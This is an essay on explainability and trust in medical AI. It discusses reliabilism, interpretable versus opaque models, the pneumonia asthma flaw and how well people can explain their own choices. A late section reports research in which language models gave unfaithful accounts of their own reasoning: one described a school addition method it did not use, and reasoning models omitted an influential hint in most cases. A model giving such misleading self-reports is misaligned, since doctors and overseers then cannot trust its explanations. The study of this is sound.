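Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that we should ask which decisions need explaining, whoever or whatever makes them, rather than require the decision-maker to be explicable in general. If his daughter hits her brother, he asks her to explain herself, but he doesn't mind if she suddenly starts dancing and can't say why. It would be silly to require an explanation for everything a child does, because the need for one depends on what the child has done and whom it might harm.

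He thinks rejecting a loan application needs an explanation, but classifying a mole as possibly cancerous does not. Doctors classify moles mostly by looking, and they find it hard to describe what a malignant one looks like. If a program does it better, he sees no reason to demand more from the program than from the doctor. He says the same about a system that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster on average.

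Robbins makes these cases look safer than they are. He says the mole program's decision simply leads to a biopsy, which is true if it labels the mole malignant. If it wrongly labels a melanoma harmless, the patient may go home without a biopsy. He also says the emergency system can't cause harm, because an operator who gets no alert is no worse off than before. But in a footnote he accepts that operators might stop listening for cardiac arrest themselves once they expect the system to catch it. Both programs may still be worth using if they do more good than harm, but people have to measure both the good and the harm.

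Robbins also disagrees with London about serious decisions. He points out that if the world's best heart surgeon left a sponge inside a patient, nobody would accept her excellent record as a reason for leaving it there. So he doesn't think a model's record can justify a particular decision that needs justifying. He would leave such decisions to people or to programs whose rules people have written.

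The "catch" in Robbins's title is a dilemma for anyone who wants machine learning to be explainable. An explanation lets a person accept or overrule a decision only if that person can tell good considerations from bad ones. A bank employee can approve a loan decision based on income and rent, and reject one based on the applicant's height. But Robbins argues that if the bank already knows which considerations are acceptable, it can write them into an ordinary program and doesn't need machine learning. If it doesn't know, its staff can't use the explanation to check the decision. For example, if a diagnostic program relied on a very specific eye colour, a doctor could not say whether that was a good reason until somebody had studied it.

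The pneumonia case doesn't fit either half of the dilemma well. Doctors could see that something was wrong with the asthma rule even without a complete list of the facts that should affect a patient's risk. People can often recognise a mistake without knowing the correct answer, as a diner can tell that soup is too salty without knowing the recipe. Caruana and colleagues only suspected that the chest pain pattern was misleading, and planned to remove or edit it if further investigation confirmed this. The explanation helped them decide what to investigate, though it wasn't enough to settle whether they should accept the model's reasoning.

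Knowing which considerations are acceptable also isn't enough to write the program. Everyone agrees that age affects a patient's chance of surviving pneumonia, but someone still has to specify how much. In Caruana and colleagues' model, age's contribution to the risk score rises from −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those aged 85 and over. That 0.6 difference multiplies the odds of dying by about 1.8, leaving aside the terms that combine age with other features. A doctor could judge whether this is plausible but probably couldn't have supplied the number, let alone the numbers for 45 other features.

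Robbins could reply that once machine learning has found these numbers, people can copy them into an ordinary program. Such a program would almost be an interpretable model. He also accepts that explanations can teach doctors something new, but he calls this an epistemic benefit, not a moral requirement. That distinction is hard to maintain here, because what doctors learned from the asthma rule could have stopped them from sending home patients who would then die. His dilemma is a stronger argument against the narrower hope that a bank or hospital can make any opaque decision acceptable by attaching a list of reasons to it.

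### What makes an unexplained result trustworthy

People who rely on a model without an explanation need some other reason to believe it. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) propose computational reliabilism, which Durán and a colleague first developed for computer simulations. Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. You are justified in believing there is a cup on your desk because your eyesight is generally good, even if you know nothing about the retina. Computational reliabilism applies this idea to the outputs of algorithms.

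Written as an inequality, the basic claim is:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given an unreliable process that has been lucky so far)

By this account, reliability is more than a run of correct answers. A doctor who has seen only twenty good results from a program can't tell whether it is reliable or lucky, so she needs other signs. Durán and Jongsma give four, which they call reliability indicators. They also imagine a program called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses. The last column of the table adds invented details to show how each indicator could apply to it.

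| Indicator | What people check | Example with dose-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Whether results match known solutions (verification) and experimental data (validation) | Pharmacists compare its doses with ones they have worked out by hand, then with drug levels in patients' blood |
| Robustness analysis | Whether a result reflects core features of the model or is an accident of how people built it | Engineers retrain it from different starting settings and see whether the doses stay nearly the same |
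| History of successful and unsuccessful implementations | How well the methods behind it have worked before | The developers reuse a technique that worked in earlier dosing programs and avoid one that failed |
| Expert knowledge | Whether specialists endorse the results | Oncologists review unusual doses and reject one that is too high for a patient with damaged kidneys |

Nobody has to follow dose-AI's internal steps to make these checks. Durán and Jongsma add that trying to expose those steps often raises the same problem again. If a second program explains the first, users need a reason to believe the second, which may be equally opaque. This is a good objection to post hoc explanations, but it has much less force against interpretable models, because a doctor who reads the curves in the pneumonia model is looking at the model itself.

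Their position on transparency is also unstable. They say at the start that computational reliabilism does not require it, but later propose transparency as an additional indicator and call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. If it is necessary, an opaque program can't be shown to be reliable. They probably mean that transparency helps where it is available, which is a sensible but less distinctive view. Several commentators questioned this part of the theory. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that worries about the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency were among the most prominent.

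Doctors can disagree about treatment even when a program is fully reliable. Suppose one detects a raised risk that a premature baby will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups believe the result but disagree about which risk is worse. Durán and Jongsma therefore hold that reliable results are necessary but not sufficient to justify treatment, and that doctors and patients must still discuss how to act on them.

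Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory by sorting the indicators into three groups: technical performance, scientific practice, and the social processes by which experts accept a method. He also explains why accuracy alone doesn't amount to reliability. In 2016 two computer scientists, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from other people by their facial features. It reached an AUC of 0.954. Durán takes this to mean that the network classified about 95% of faces correctly, which is not what AUC measures, but the score was high. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had found a real pattern in the original photos.

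Durán still counts the network as unreliable, because a man's face cannot justify the belief that he is a criminal. This seems right, but it changes the reliability view, because Durán has to use background knowledge about which facts could be evidence of crime to reject the network. He is judging reasons, which is what an explanation is supposed to let people do. But he only needs to know what the network takes in and what it is supposed to detect, not how it gets from one to the other.

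*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes reliability as giving people only *defeasible* reasons to use an output in their decisions, meaning ones that new information can defeat. An oncologist may have good grounds to trust dose-AI until she hears that another hospital has found a fault in it. The paper proposes a further indicator, whether people and an AI do better together than either does alone.

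### When a model moves to another hospital

A model's reliability always depends on where it is used. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin warns that accuracy on X-rays can drop substantially after a change as small as new equipment.

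The pneumonia data show how this could happen. In 91% of the records, the patient's heart rate was recorded as zero, which meant that nobody had measured it or that staff had assumed it was normal. No patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, the range for most healthy people. If another hospital entered a healthy patient's actual rate of 75, the model would have to handle a value absent from its training data. Patients without a result for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, had a lower risk, probably because doctors didn't order the test for people who looked well. At a hospital that tested everyone, that clue would disappear. Caruana and colleagues noticed both quirks because they could look at the model's curves. Testing the model at the second hospital might have revealed a fall in accuracy, but not its cause.

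A well-known failure involved a sepsis detection program sold by the medical records company Epic. A 2021 investigation, described in Hackstadt's March 2026 overview *Beyond Explainability*, found that the program performed worse than Epic had claimed and produced many false alarms. The program also relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, such as their ordering a diagnostic test. A program that relies on such signs can score quite well on old records while giving doctors little useful warning.

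Hackstadt blames the program's opacity for hiding this circular logic. London's supporters could answer that outsiders exposed the failure by checking the program's performance, as they recommend, and that the real mistake was using it before anyone had checked it properly. But their position depends on someone requiring those checks. Hackstadt says the US Food and Drug Administration exempted certain clinical decision-support tools from regulation in January 2026. A hospital with neither an explanation nor an independent test has little to rely on besides the vendor's claims.

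### Whether accuracy requires opacity

London's charge of lethal prejudice assumes that hospitals lose accuracy when they choose models they can understand. Rudin calls it a myth that they must. Her claim is strongest for structured data, such as tables of ages and test results, where each entry means something to an expert. She writes that complicated methods often perform no better than simple ones on such data once it is well prepared.

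Her experience comes partly from predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Accuracy improved more when the team looked at what a readable model had learned, found mistakes in the data or in their own assumptions, and corrected them.

Caruana and colleagues' results also support her. The table gives the AUC for five methods on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The first three produce models that people can read, at least in principle. The other two combine many small decision rules, which makes them very hard to follow.

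| Method | Readable? | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Separate curves for each feature | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves plus pairs of features | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forests | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The best readable model performed best on pneumonia and practically tied for best on readmission. The table doesn't include neural networks, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a 2017 conference abstract, the new pneumonia model was as accurate as the best networks from the original project. So the researchers in the 1990s had to choose between an accurate network and a weaker but readable logistic regression model partly because they didn't yet have better readable models.

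Another of Rudin's examples is less useful for medicine. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. A three-rule model based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate on data from one Florida county. But Rudin thinks COMPAS would be interpretable if its makers published it. The comparison shows that courts may not need a secret model, but it provides little evidence about deep neural networks.

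Rudin qualifies her claim. She accepts that deep learning brings major gains in computer vision, where interpretability is harder to define, although she thinks designers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. Readable models also take more skill and computation to produce. She had never come across a serious decision that needed a complete black box, but she allowed that one might exist. Her argument is also hard to apply to chatbots, because three rules or a page of curves couldn't replace a program that discusses a patient's symptoms in ordinary language.

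Hackstadt reports that recent research either finds the loss of accuracy in clinical settings fairly small or rejects the idea of a trade-off. This is a student intern's summary of other people's work and gives no figures, so it adds only a little to the earlier comparisons. A hospital should expect the answer to vary by task. Rudin suggests finding out by requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Her stricter proposal would ban black boxes from some high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. London could accept both proposals, since neither would require patients to give up accuracy.

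*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to London by arguing that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems even when black boxes are more accurate, and that designers should take this preference seriously. It could matter for patients too. If doctors ignore a program they don't understand, patients don't benefit from its extra accuracy. But the preference can also be the prejudice London describes, so a hospital should find out whether doctors make better decisions with the system they prefer.

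### A comparison of two models

An invented example shows how these disagreements fit together. A hospital wants a program to detect a serious disease. Among 1,000 patients who have it, an opaque model misses 50 and an interpretable model misses 80. Either model may also contain a hidden flaw, such as a pattern that holds only in old records. Call the probability of a flaw *q*, and assume that it is the same for both. A flaw would add 200 misses to the opaque model's total before anyone noticed. It would add only 50 to the other's, because staff who can read the model would catch it sooner. The expected numbers of misses are:

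opaque model: 50 + 200q

interpretable model: 80 + 50q

The opaque model is better when 50 + 200q < 80 + 50q, which simplifies to 150q < 30, or q < 0.2.

| Probability of a flaw (q) | Opaque model | Interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 70 | 85 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 95 |

London and Caruana could agree on this arithmetic and still choose different models if they disagreed about *q* or about how quickly people would notice a flaw. Rudin would question the first pair of numbers. If better methods reduced the interpretable model's ordinary misses from 80 to 56, the opaque model would be better only if *q* were below 0.04. If both models had the same number of ordinary misses, any chance of a flaw would make the interpretable model the better choice.

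Validation can estimate the 50 and 80 misses fairly well. The hospital runs both models on patients whose diagnoses it has confirmed and counts the misses. With 1,000 sick patients, 50 misses is consistent with a true miss rate between roughly 4% and 6.5%. These estimates apply to patients like the ones in the test, treated and recorded in the same way.

The 200 and the 50 are harder to estimate because they depend on how people behave after something goes wrong. The hospital could look at how long similar faults have lasted elsewhere. It could also plant a known flaw in copies of both models and see how long its staff take to find it. This would test the example's assumption that people catch flaws sooner in a model they can read. But staff who are good at finding planted flaws might still be poor at finding ones nobody has thought of.

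Validation is least informative about *q*, although it can help. Suppose the hospital starts with a *q* of 0.3, which favours the interpretable model. It then tries the opaque model at a second hospital, where a flaw would show up 80% of the time and a sound model would always pass. If the model passes, the probability that it has a flaw falls to:

(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) ≈ 0.08

The opaque model would now be the better choice even if the interpretable model passed the same test, giving both this lower probability. This is the best argument for London's testing programme, because a good test can make an opaque model safe enough to prefer.

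However, a test at a second hospital works only if that hospital differs from the first in a way that would reveal the flaw. It would probably have treated asthmatic patients the same way, so its records would have contained the same misleading pattern. The network would have passed, and the probability of a flaw would have stayed close to 0.3. The only test that could have exposed the flaw was a trial in which the model influenced admissions, whereas a readable rule exposed it without putting anyone at risk.

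The totals also don't show which patients were missed. Two hundred extra misses would be harmful even if spread evenly across the population, but a flaw like the asthma rule would concentrate them in one group. Robbins notes that the mole program, which outperformed dermatologists, did poorly on patients with dark skin. He observes that this problem has nothing to do with explaining the program's decisions, because the program did not use skin colour as a reason for them. Counting errors separately for each group would reveal such a problem in any model.

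### What this does to the argument for a new ethics

The case for reliability gives good grounds to reject Károly's unstated premise that existing ethics works only where someone can explain a decision by its internal steps. A doctor who prescribes lithium can act rightly without knowing how it works, and so can one who follows a well-tested program for reading scans. Whether using the program is permissible depends on what people know about its errors, its limits and the alternatives. Examining a program's internal steps is one way to learn about these, and was a very good one in the pneumonia project, but the moral requirement is to avoid carelessly exposing patients to risk.

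A weaker premise still holds, that nobody should use a system on patients without adequate grounds for trusting it. But that applies to drugs, scanners and surgeons as much as to AI, so it doesn't call for a new ethics of robots.

Reliability is less helpful when someone is owed a reason as well as a good result, like the patient sent home with pneumonia. If the hospital tells her that its model is right 95% of the time, she learns why the hospital trusts the model but not why it sent her home.

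## Whether machine reasoning is harder to explain than human reasoning

A doctor who decides to send the pneumonia patient home might explain that her oxygen level is normal and her fever is falling. He may be wrong about what influenced him, but she will probably take this as a true account of how he decided, because people generally assume that others know their own reasons. If he is wrong, his explanation has the same defect as a chatbot's fluent but inaccurate account of its own advice.

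If doctors are as opaque as machines, patients have always depended on opaque decision-makers, and people have found ways to handle this within existing ethics. Károly's case would then be much weaker. Supporters of a fifth principle would have to either condemn much of ordinary medicine or explain why their principle applies only to machines. London, who thinks the opacity of machine learning is not very different from that of routine medical decisions, would have another reason to judge both by their results. But if doctors can explain themselves in a way that machines can't, patients lose that explanation when a hospital replaces a doctor's judgement with a program's, and the hospital may need new norms to make up for the loss.

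### How well people know their own reasons

Most of the evidence that people can't reliably explain their own choices comes from experiments in which psychologists secretly influence a choice and then ask people why they made it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes one of the best-known examples, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave its position as a reason, and when interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it. Position also affected the choices of 378 people who compared four different nightgowns.

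In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even this may not have been real insight, because for some words many more students reported being influenced than could have been.

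Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by applying general theories about what causes such choices. Shoppers, for example, believe that people choose stockings for their quality, so they give quality as their own reason. These theories are often correct, which makes the explanations correct too. A doctor who says she admitted a patient because of his low oxygen level may likewise be repeating a textbook reason for admission. She will often be right, since textbooks also shaped her decisions. She is most likely to be wrong when something medically irrelevant influenced her, which is also when the patient would benefit most from knowing the truth.

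The experiments can't show how common such mistakes are. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than people's reports. They also measured influence across a group, so they couldn't tell which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order.

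Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to secretly hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including switches that people claimed in later interviews to have noticed, the total was no more than 26%.

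In the other trials, people mostly explained a choice they hadn't made. Some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, which can't have been their original reasons. Others revealed their original reasons, for example by praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling. Three raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which came from switched trials. On average, explanations of switched choices scored the same as explanations of real ones.

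*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) questions whether people fail to notice the switch. In two experiments with 64 participants in total, a computer switched the pictures while a camera measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Their pupils widened after a switch whether or not they reported it. The paper presents this as conclusive evidence that people often notice the switch and keep quiet about it. That claim is too strong, because pupils might react to an unexpected picture before the person realises what is wrong with it, and some of the comparisons involved very few people. Even if the claim is correct, the explanations are no more accurate, because people would have knowingly defended a choice they hadn't made, perhaps to avoid an awkward conversation with the experimenter.

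*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that people can report how they make choices. In the main experiments, each person made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two films to watch. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the amount of traffic nearby. People then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best fitted their choices. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, the average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two experiments with homes and 0.57 in the one with films.

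The researchers also showed the choices to other people and paid them for guessing the weights accurately. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices, which suggests that the choosers had some direct knowledge of their own reasons and weren't just working them out from their behaviour.

These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues told people which nine attributes to consider and did not ask whether anything else had affected them. Nisbett and Wilson tested an influence that nobody was thinking about. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed the things they considered, but much less well whether anything else affected them.

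*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) offers a different defence of introspection, arguing that researchers in the stocking experiment asked people about the causes of their decision, whereas introspection could only ever inform them about the process of deciding. This may be a fair defence, but it doesn't help a patient who suspects that her doctor sent her home because of her accent, since she wants to know what caused the decision.

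None of these experiments tested clinicians, and the stocking shoppers had little at stake. A doctor who weighs a patient's age, oxygen level and blood pressure is roughly like someone comparing homes, so she can probably say with some accuracy how much each factor mattered. When something she never considered affects her decision, such as the order in which she saw her patients, she is more like the stocking shoppers, and asking her about it would be of little use. Her hospital could learn more by comparing her decisions across hundreds of patients, which is also how auditors look for bias in a program.

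Hospitals also keep records, which the shoppers didn't have. A colleague can check in the notes that the patient's oxygen level was normal and judge whether that was a good reason to send her home, but he can't check whether it was the doctor's reason. He shouldn't rely on how confident or detailed the doctor's explanation is, since people were just as confident and detailed when explaining why they chose faces they had actually rejected.

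### Whether machines should meet a higher standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, agree that transparency is desirable. But they use evidence about people's limited self-knowledge to argue that critics of AI apply a double standard, expecting more transparency from AI than people can provide. When we ask someone to explain a decision, we want to hear about her beliefs and aims, not what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should be enough for a program. For instance, a hospital might say that the program rated a patient as low risk because it treated her normal oxygen level as a sign of recovery.

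Zerilli later proposed testing whether such explanations predict a program's outputs at least as accurately as people's explanations predict their own decisions. This is a sensible minimum, because an explanation that doesn't help anyone predict what a program will do next is probably wrong about how it works. But to apply the test, researchers would first have to measure how well doctors' explanations predict their later decisions, which probably varies a lot between doctors.

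Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, which does look doubtful. If driverless cars crashed as often as human drivers, it would still be reasonable to want the cars to crash less, especially if engineers knew how to make them safer.

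The first premise is also stronger than the experiments justify. The experiments show that people are often mistaken about their reasons, but people's explanations may still sometimes be better than a machine's.

Other philosophers openly defend a higher standard for machines. One of their reasons is that beliefs and aims are the wrong kind of explanation when a device malfunctions. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Investigators needed to know that the software relied on a single sensor, which was giving false readings. Saying that the software "believed" the planes were about to stall is true in a way, but it doesn't identify that fault. A hospital whose program suddenly starts rating every patient as low risk needs the same kind of technical explanation.

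When beliefs and aims no longer explain what a person does, we look for a physical cause, as doctors do with an epileptic seizure. Explaining a machine's behavior in the same way isn't really a double standard. The only difference is that engineers can usually take a machine apart.

Privacy is a better reason to treat machine and human reasoning differently. To find out why a doctor discharged a patient, a hospital may interview the doctor and read her notes, but it may not search her diary or insist on a brain scan. A program has no private life to protect, so its users can demand much more thorough inspection. A program is also easier to redesign than a doctor. When developers can offer an interpretable model that works equally well, a hospital gives up very little by insisting on it.

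Experiments suggest that people demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms. This shows only that the double standard is popular, but the arguments from privacy and redesign could justify it even if machines were no more opaque than people. Neither argument requires a new ethics, because both concern what a hospital can reasonably ask for, and it can ask for more when asking does less harm and is less of a burden.

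### What a doctor's social setting can explain

Supporters of explicability as a fifth principle have more at stake in the comparison with doctors. Their opponents can argue:

1. If explicability is a principle, medicine must not rely on decisions that nobody can understand or answer for.
2. Doctors make such decisions all the time.
3. So doctors violate the principle all the time.

One reply is to deny the second line. Even if a doctor can't report her own reasons, other people can find them in her training, the norms of her profession and the habits of her hospital. Suppose she sends patients with mild pneumonia home because of a guideline her hospital adopted years ago, which she has followed for so long that she no longer thinks about it. On this view, anyone who finds the guideline can explain her decisions, even if she can't. The patterns that a machine learning system extracts from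 its data have no such background, so its decisions remain unexplained.

The reply works well for routine decisions like this one, but opponents are usually thinking of intuitive ones. Suppose a doctor with 20 years' experience looks at a pneumonia patient whose measurements are all reassuring and says she should stay in hospital. When she asks why, he can say only that something about her worries him.

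The doctor's hunch might come from a forgotten lesson, perhaps that patients who are struggling to breathe can look calmer as they become exhausted. A colleague with similar training might recognise the sign and tell the patient about it. The social explanation then succeeds because it recovers a medical reason that she and other doctors can assess.

But the hunch might come from the thousands of patients he has seen, and match nothing in any textbook or guideline. His experience then explains why his hunches tend to be good, and the hospital's rules explain why he may act on them, but neither explains why he is worried about this patient. We can say just as much about an opaque program. Its developers chose the examples it learned from and what it should predict, and a regulator may have approved it for this use. If that isn't enough to explain the program's output, then his experience and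 the hospital's rules aren't enough to explain his hunch.

A hunch can also come from prejudice. A doctor may feel sure that a patient is faking pain to get drugs, because everyone on his ward thinks that about patients from a certain part of town. The ward's habits explain the hunch well and show that nobody should act on it. But machine reasoning can have social explanations too. Researchers explained the bias in the American health care program by finding that its developers had used the cost of treatment to measure medical need.

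So the reply doesn't show that doctors are generally easier to explain than machines. Wilks writes in *A moral companion* that human action is "as opaque as is much machine decision making". In his view, traditional ethics assumed that moral reasoning was transparent. Its two main theories describe people as calculating what to do from rules or from consequences, but nobody actually does this. Society manages anyway, partly because courts find the best available explanation of a person's actions in terms of motives and desires. Wilks suggests that courts might one day do the same for machines. He would also like both people and machines to have a software companion that knows their history and can suggest why they acted as they did.

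Wilks's history partly supports Károly, since it implies that existing ethics rested on a false assumption about how decision-makers reason. But courts have judged people for centuries even though the assumption is false, so holding people to moral standards can't depend on its being true.

A more convincing difference between doctors and machines is that doctors are expected to act consistently with the reasons they give. If a doctor tells her colleagues that she sends patients home when their oxygen level is above a certain figure, and the next day she keeps a similar patient in hospital, they will expect her to explain the difference. She therefore has an incentive to follow her stated reason from then on, even if it was not what influenced her the first time.

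Some evidence suggests that people do this. In a follow-up to the experiment with faces, people who had explained why they "chose" a face they had in fact rejected tended to pick that face when they saw the pair again. In a similar experiment on political opinions, false feedback changed people's views, and the change lasted at least a week, especially among those who had given reasons for it. Although people's explanations were wrong about the past, they predicted fairly well what those people would do next.

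A separate program that explains an opaque model has no such effect on the model. If it reports that the model relies on age when the model relies on ethnicity, the report will stay false until a person finds the mistake. Chatbots are a less clear case, because the reasons a chatbot writes become part of the text it is working from and can influence the rest of the conversation. But unless developers give it a memory or retrain it, a reason it gave to one patient will not affect what it tells the next.

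This gives patients a reason to prefer a doctor's explanation, because they can hold her to it. But the explanation may still be a bad one, since a doctor can invent a bad reason on the spot and then apply it conscientiously for years.

### What models report about their own reasoning

Explanations of AI decisions also vary in faithfulness, meaning how accurately they report what produced the output. Many are generated after the fact by a second program. One well-known method, LIME, makes small changes to a case, records how the opaque model's output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. If the model diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing, a headache and a lack of fatigue as the factors that mattered most. But the model doesn't use this formula, which only approximates its behavior for similar patients. Rudin points out that a completely faithful explanation would be equivalent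 to the model, so nobody would need the original.

Language models can also explain themselves in words. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic checked one such explanation against what happened inside the model. They asked it to add 36 and 59. To trace how it reached the answer, they used a simplified version of the model whose parts were easier to interpret. The model had used two processes at once. One estimated the total, while the other worked out the last digit from the 6 and the 9. If the first process narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, and the second requires it to end in 5, the answer must be 95.

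When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1. This is probably because the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of adding during training. Nisbett and Wilson described people in much the same way. Like the shoppers, the model gave the standard account of how such a result is reached, which in this case was wrong.

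The school method still shows that 95 is correct, so the false explanation of the model's reasoning does no harm here. A diagnosis can rarely be checked this way. If a model gives a textbook argument for a diagnosis that it reached in some other way, the argument may make the diagnosis seem better supported than it is.

The tracing experiment also reverses the usual comparison between people and machines. Researchers could see that the model's account was wrong because they could examine how it had worked out the answer, but they can't examine in comparable detail how a person adds two numbers in her head. In this one task, outsiders could discover more about the model's reasoning than about a person's, even though the model probably described its own reasoning less accurately than a competent adult would.

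Anthropic said that the method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short, simple prompts. It also said that people needed a few hours to understand the results for prompts of only tens of words, which is too long for a hospital to spend on every patient.

Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested explanations on a larger scale in 2025. They studied reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The researchers gave the models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

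In this experiment, as in the one with word pairs, researchers introduced an influence, confirmed that it changed the answers, and checked whether the explanations mentioned it.

| Who explained the choice | What influenced it | How often they mentioned the influence |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing stockings | Position in the row | Never unprompted; virtually all denied it when asked |
| Students in the word-pair experiment | Pairs they had memorised | Almost never unprompted; about a third accepted it when asked |
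| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A hint in the question | 25% of cases |
| DeepSeek R1 | A hint in the question | 39% of cases |

The figures make it hard to argue that machines need a new ethics because their explanations are unreliable, since people's explanations are unreliable too. They don't show that the models were more honest or self-aware than the people. A hint about the answer is much more obvious than the position of some stockings, and anyone who relied on it would find it easy to mention.

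A doctor may mistake a model's repetition of a colleague's opinion for an independent second opinion. Suppose the notes on the pneumonia patient include a colleague's remark that the patient can probably go home. The doctor asks a reasoning model for advice, and it recommends discharge, citing the patient's normal oxygen level and falling fever. If the colleague's remark had decided the model's answer, the doctor would think that two independent judgements agreed when there was only one. She could find out by removing the remark and asking again, which is easier to do with a model than with another colleague who has already read it.

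Both results concern models from 2025, and written reasoning doesn't necessarily become more informative as models improve. A hospital that approved a model because its doctors could follow the written reasoning would therefore need to check each new version.

### Whether the opacity will last

Károly expects machines to become harder to understand as they advance. Some philosophers go further and think that part of the problem is permanent. In their view, so many factors interact in a large network that no explanation of an output could be complete, accurate and understandable at the same time. Such networks would be essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, meaning that humans, by their nature, could never know everything relevant about them.

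That may well be true, but useful explanations are rarely complete. Doctors can explain to a patient why her kidney is failing, even though nobody could follow every chemical reaction in it. The pneumonia researchers needed to know only whether their network treated asthma as a sign of low risk. A tracing method that revealed such an error would have been useful even if it left most of the network unexplained.

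It is harder to predict whether researchers will find explanations like this for most medical decisions. The addition example is encouraging because the model's method, which nobody programmed into it, turned out to have a fairly short description. But addition follows simple rules, and a judgement that depends on small contributions from hundreds of details in a patient's records might have no short description. Failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists, since a better technique might succeed later.

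Success in a laboratory also might not help hospitals much. Anthropic's researchers could examine Anthropic's model, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't look inside it. If developers learned to explain their models and kept the results to themselves, the models would stay opaque to doctors and patients, but only because of secrecy, which the law can fix.

Suppose tracing became reliable, and cheap enough that any hospital could get a faithful and readable account of any output. Károly's reason for a new ethics would then disappear, because a moral theory designed for machines that nobody can understand would no longer apply to anything.

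If explanations became easy to get, a duty to explain would survive and probably become stricter. At the moment, a hospital that can't explain a program's output can truthfully say that nobody else could either, but it would then lose that excuse. Medicine's duty to protect patients has come to require more in this way before. Once hospitals could cheaply and continuously monitor a patient's blood oxygen during an operation, it became careless for an anaesthetist not to do so.

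Even if we could trace a program's reasoning perfectly, a doctor's reasoning would be no easier to explain. A patient could then get a full account of why the program recommended sending her home, but only a plausible story about why the doctor agreed. If opacity were enough to call for a new ethics, we would then need one for doctors rather than for machines.

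## Whether explanations protect patients in practice

Even cheap and accurate explanations would protect patients only if doctors used them well. Floridi and colleagues want explicability partly because it helps people prevent harm. Ursin and colleagues derive a duty to explain from non-maleficence. That argument works only if doctors who understand a program catch more of its errors. Both arguments depend on how doctors behave, which researchers can test by giving doctors wrong advice with and without an explanation.

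Amann and colleagues describe how an explanation is supposed to help. They compare AI with a laboratory test, where doctors know in general which chemical reactions lead to results but can't explain any individual result. An AI program can both rank the inputs that matter overall and list those that mattered for a particular patient. The list lets a doctor check whether a prediction rests on something odd. If a program diagnosed pneumonia mainly because of a patient's bones, for example, the doctor should become suspicious.

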